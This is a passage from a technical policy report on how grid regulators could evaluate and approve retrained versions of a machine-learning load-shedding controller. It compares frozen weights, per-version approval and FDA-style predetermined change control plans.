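The five-yearly evaluation is more demanding. The planning coordinator can evaluate the logic table by simulating the loss of the two named lines on an up-to-date grid model. To evaluate the learned controller, it would have to repeat a large set of fault simulations, because new data centres or solar plants could create voltage patterns that never occurred in training. Five years may be too long to wait, and NERC allows an earlier evaluation after a material change to the grid. The utility could agree on a trigger for one, such as measurements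 being outside the training range for 88 hours in a year, or 1% of the time.

The database has to include each scheme's purpose, triggering conditions, actions and approval date, but doesn't have to include its software version. The coordinator may ask for more, so it could also record the version, the vendor and the grid model used in training, which would help it trace faults that schemes share.

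### Frozen weights, version approval or an approved range

| Option | What the owner may change without a new review | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights for the controller's service life | Nothing in the network | The network becomes outdated as the grid changes |
| Approve each retrained version | Nothing, but it can submit new versions | Each review may take four months |
| Approve a range of changes in advance | Anything within the agreed range | The range may allow a harmful change |

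Freezing the controller's weights is the easiest option to check, and it is reasonable where the grid changes slowly. Elsewhere, the utility would eventually have to retrain or retire the controller. Approving each version allows retraining, and the work should get easier once the coordinator has the test cases and a grid model. The coordinator would still need to repeat every test for each version, because retraining leaves no unchanged part of the neural network that it can safely skip.

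The third option has a precedent in medicine. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, including one that uses machine learning. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

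A plan for the load-shedding controller might allow the utility to install a retrained version if it met all these conditions:

- The inputs, the outputs and the 250 MW cap stay the same.
- The new version passes a set of tests that the coordinator keeps secret from the developers.
- Its decisions differ from those of the originally approved version by no more than 30 MW in any test.
- It runs for 30 days without control of the breakers, and engineers review its decisions.
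- The utility can return to the previous version within minutes.

Each retrained version has to be compared with the original. If each version could differ by 30 MW from the one before, five rounds of retraining could move a decision by 150 MW without breaking the rule.

Grid regulators already accept some changes in advance. The Jim Bridger scheme recalculates its arming levels every 200 milliseconds, and Australia exempts automatic mode changes that AEMO has accepted. But engineers know the possible changes beforehand in both cases, while retraining a model could produce almost any set of weights. PRC-012-2 also has no procedure for advance approval. A coordinator might treat changes within an agreed range like changes of level, but this would stretch the exemption and an auditor might disagree, so NERC would do better to amend the standard.

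The FDA's approach also carries less risk for many medical devices than it would for the load-shedding controller. A doctor can often check a program's reading of a scan before acting on it, and a hospital may see thousands of cases in the weeks after an update. The controller acts before anyone can check its decision and may operate once a year or less, so a harmful update could go unnoticed until an emergency.

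The coordinator should therefore begin by approving each version of a controller that could black out a city. After several rounds, it would have evidence of how much retraining usually changes the controller's decisions, and could use it to decide whether any range is narrow enough to approve in advance.
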